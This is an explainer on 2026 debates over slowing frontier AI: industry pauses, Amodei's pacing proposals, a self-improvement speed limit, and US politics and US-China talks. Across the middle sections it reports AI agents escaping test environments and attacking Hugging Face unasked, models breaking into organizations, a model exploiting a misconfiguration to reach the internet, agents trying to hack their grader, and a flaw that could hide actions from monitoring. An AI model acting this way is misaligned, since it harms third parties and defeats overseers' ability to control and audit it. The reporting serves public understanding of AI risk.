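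Buterin's own experience supports this. After some people objected to the winners of a quadratic funding round, he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's grant. Many people hated the idea, and he concluded that groups without a central authority find it very hard to deal with things they consider harmful. The locks he proposes for AI chips would therefore depend on three international bodies, any one of which could shut down most of the world's AI by withholding its signature.

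That is a lot of power for a movement that distrusts central control, although the three bodies could use it only to stop everyone at once. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather have a single organization control advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. Most respondents were his followers, so the polls are weak evidence about the wider public. But they suggest that people who distrust central control may accept a limit on AI more readily if it applies to everyone.

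## What happened when AI developers tried to slow down?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

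In 2026 two leading developers stopped some of their work for days or weeks at a time, and their chief executives asked for rules that would slow the whole industry. The American government had spent the previous year trying to speed AI up. If Land is right that nobody can steer technology, these attempts to slow down should have made little difference.

### How accelerationist ideas reached Washington

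Andreessen's access to that government is well documented. In July 2024 he and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, partly because they disliked the Biden administration's plans for AI. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at their firm, became a White House adviser on AI. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who opposed strict AI rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another early backer.

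David Sacks, also a venture capitalist, was the White House's chief adviser on AI from January 2025 to March 2026. He and two other officials signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which described a race for "global dominance" and recommended removing rules that slowed the industry. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

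Accelerationist philosophy's influence on these documents is harder to show. The plan doesn't cite Land or e/acc, and neither shares its goal of one nation dominating the others. The plan also recommends export controls on chips and government tests of AI models for security risks, which are forms of steering. Andreessen's firm wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and the December order served that aim. But OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted much the same, so Trump might well have signed the order without any accelerationist influence.

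The industry's allies didn't always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. By March 2026 the White House was asking Congress to protect children and keep electricity prices down, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Pauses after break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later adopted.

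Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety by 18 August. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic had similar trouble. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

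In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. It then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several, including through previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

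OpenAI announced this on 23 October, when it had already been training again for twice as long as it had paused. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in its systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes.

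Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Not every delay followed an accident. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June, before any of these incidents became public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through the delay.

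### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He began with the harm that delay can cause. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down anyway. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like this could be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

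His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

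Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could also have used six months in 2023, as the letter's signatories wanted. AP reported in December 2026 that American legislators had not yet decided whether to set up a Senate committee on AI.

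Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold what they had developed from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding a release protects people from its misuse, but does nothing about AI that speeds up research inside the company. The OpenAI model that escaped in the summer had not been on sale.

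### The objections

Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said companies were free to slow themselves down but should get no special rules. This is consistent with a belief in markets, but it leaves each company like Alexander's fish farmers, who lose money if they run a filter while the others don't. American competition law also makes it risky for rivals to agree to produce less. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

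Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, objected that a slowdown would benefit the incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a related criticism of Amodei's later proposals, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said that companies with many lawyers get to write the rules that apply to them, and that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would control it.

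Whether a delay benefits incumbents depends on whom it covers. A delay that applied only to the most advanced developers would help their competitors catch up, while one that applied to anyone who reached the frontier would tend to preserve the existing order. Burry's objection is stronger against the second kind, and Le Pogam's worry about officials applies to both.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for far too little. Häggström, the mathematician who rejected Bostrom's case for speed, compared the AI companies to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei to be suggesting that they slow to about 50, but he wanted them to stop.

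### Would China win?

Trump rejected the slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". He argued that the country with the best AI will gain a decisive advantage, that China will not slow down, and that America's lead is too small to survive a delay.

Amodei accepts some of this. According to Freedom Bunker, he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If every new American model arrived three months later than planned while Chinese developers kept their pace, the delays to two models would use up a six-month lead.

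But the lead can change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). These measures, if they worked, would slow Chinese developers too. And if Chinese developers are close behind partly because they copy American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy.

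The Trump administration's chip policy was hard to reconcile with its fear of losing to China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Sacks and others had argued that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but the chips would also help those companies train better models, which could easily matter more than an American laboratory pausing for a few weeks.

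The first part of Trump's argument assumes that the winner would control what it built. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, finishing first would give a country no more control over it than finishing second.

Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". This criticism has some basis, since Amodei asked for China's cooperation and for tighter limits on its chips in the same essay. Those limits make pacing safer for the United States, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to see the proposal as a plan to keep China behind.

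### What governments did

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue".

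Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. On the same trip, Trump said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but added that "we have to watch it".

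An incident channel is useful even if it limits nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If limits on AI took another nine years to follow, developers would build many models in the meantime.

In the United States, Trump signed an accord on 29 September with six technology executives: Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord did not set a pace for AI development. AP says it left room for future regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

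Congress did nothing before the midterm elections. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and a president opposed to regulation. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) thought Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

Then AI became an election issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. In a September poll for AP, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

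Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Their proposals range from audits and mandatory incident reporting to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits when AI systems help build new models, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

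Trump can veto all of these. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Chip controls have better prospects, because leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill.

The libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the likelihood of a veto. Its paper *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president with broad power to shut down AI models would use it against companies he dislikes, and recommends a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge. Its example of a threshold comes from an Anthropic draft, which covers models that materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A court can easily apply this test after a disaster, but officials trying to prevent one would have to predict what a model will do, which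 leaves room for the arbitrary decisions Cato fears.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He asked Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier.

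Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. No incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.

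Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It can use the model for safety work during the wait. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it. He compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is a good one, as a simple example shows. Suppose the next model takes 160 days to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the one after it. The table shows how long the next ten models would take if the company had to wait after each one before it could start on another:

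| Waiting period | First six models | Next four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 315 days | 5 days |
| 14 days | 399 days | 61 days |
| 90 days | 855 days | 365 days |

A short wait has little effect while each model takes months to build, but a large effect once models take much less time to build. Land argued that a fast enough process leaves people no chance to decide anything. A wait of a fixed number of days would preserve that chance, as long as companies obeyed it, because it doesn't shrink as the process speeds up. But the example overstates the delay, since people and older models can keep working during the wait. It also assumes a self-improvement loop strong enough to halve the time it takes to build a model, and nobody knows whether such a loop exists.

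Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that six generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the level he fears. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, less than three months, in which to learn how to control a superintelligence. He now thinks that, in his car analogy, he should have said Amodei wanted to slow to 85 km/h.

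Enforcement is another problem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The use of people's ratings to train chatbots showed that the line between safety work and other research can blur. Still, investors have some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

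Evaluators could check such claims if they had enough access. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. In that case, Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would no longer apply, and the case against a pause would rest on AI's benefits and his confidence that it can be safe. Zvi doesn't see what justifies that confidence.

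OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. Altman and Brockman, who had helped fund the campaign against strict rules, wrote that companies should agree on how much smarter than people an AI may become, and should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before going further. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

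They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

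Perplexity is easy to measure and improves fairly smoothly, so it is convenient for setting a threshold. But a company can make a model much better at hacking through later training, or by running a thousand copies that work together, without improving how well it predicts text. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face got much of its strength from its size. OpenAI would also use other tests, and it might have to rely mostly on those.

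Getting every developer to agree may be harder than choosing a measure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to his staff three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicts that OpenAI will find out how difficult agreement is.

### Did AI progress slow down?

The pauses were too short to show up in any public measure. Suppose the ability of the best models, on some scale, doubles every four months. The table below shows how far a pause that stopped all progress would then put a developer behind where it would otherwise have been. The last row shows one year, the lower end of the one to two years that Amodei hoped to gain.

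| Pause | Length | Shortfall in ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 6% |
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 8% |
| Anthropic, next model | 42 days | 21% |
| Amodei's aim | 1 year | 87% |

These are upper limits, because the companies continued other research. New models come out at irregular intervals, so nobody could detect a 6 per cent shortfall. Anthropic's delay affects a model that will not start pretraining until January at the earliest, so its effects can't appear before 2027. If Amodei is right that progress sped up sharply in the summer, AI could have been advancing faster at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, even with the pauses.

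Anthropic and Google kept releasing products. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

An 11-day pause in September doesn't explain any ground Google may have gained on its rivals, because models that came out in October and November must have been in development for months. OpenAI says its pause had a "real competitive cost" but hasn't said how large it was. Investors didn't seem very worried by Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the second essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

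### Does a pause by a few companies count as steering?

Most of the pauses were decisions by a single company about its own security, so they were not steering in the sense of deliberate collective choice. OpenAI stopped training in September to fix a security problem, then resumed once it had done so, with no plan to go more slowly afterwards.

Anthropic's waiting period is closer to steering, because it is meant to slow the process itself and to serve as a model for a law. But only Anthropic adopted it, and the company can drop it. The September accord was collective but did not limit the pace. The limits on selling chips to China come closest to the definition of steering, because they are a deliberate government policy to influence how fast a technology develops. However, they target development only in another country, and the Trump administration has enforced them while opposing anything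 similar at home.

Land would have predicted most of what happened in 2026. He expects people to notice the acceleration late, and he regards their response as a temporary delay. The companies mostly paused after something had gone wrong, they resumed within weeks, and the two governments went on competing. Someone who believes in governance would have predicted much the same, because voluntary restraint is weak when rivals can profit from it, so the short pauses don't favour either view. The two sides disagree about whether a binding rule for everyone could pass and last, and by early December no country had tried such a rule to limit the pace of frontier AI.

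Land's account has more difficulty explaining why AI developers asked for the rules. If capital selects for growth, the heads of two of the most successful AI companies should be among the last to ask legislators to limit the speed of AI development. He could say that they were protecting their lead, as Burry suspects, or that asking required little sacrifice. But OpenAI went 11 days without using some of the world's most expensive computers for their main work, and Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos.

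The events of 2026 also pose a difficulty for advocates of governance, who had almost everything they could have hoped for: dangerous incidents that hurt nobody, leading developers who wanted limits, a worried public, and a summit between the two countries that matter most. The summit produced a spoken understanding about weapons but no limit on how fast anyone builds AI.
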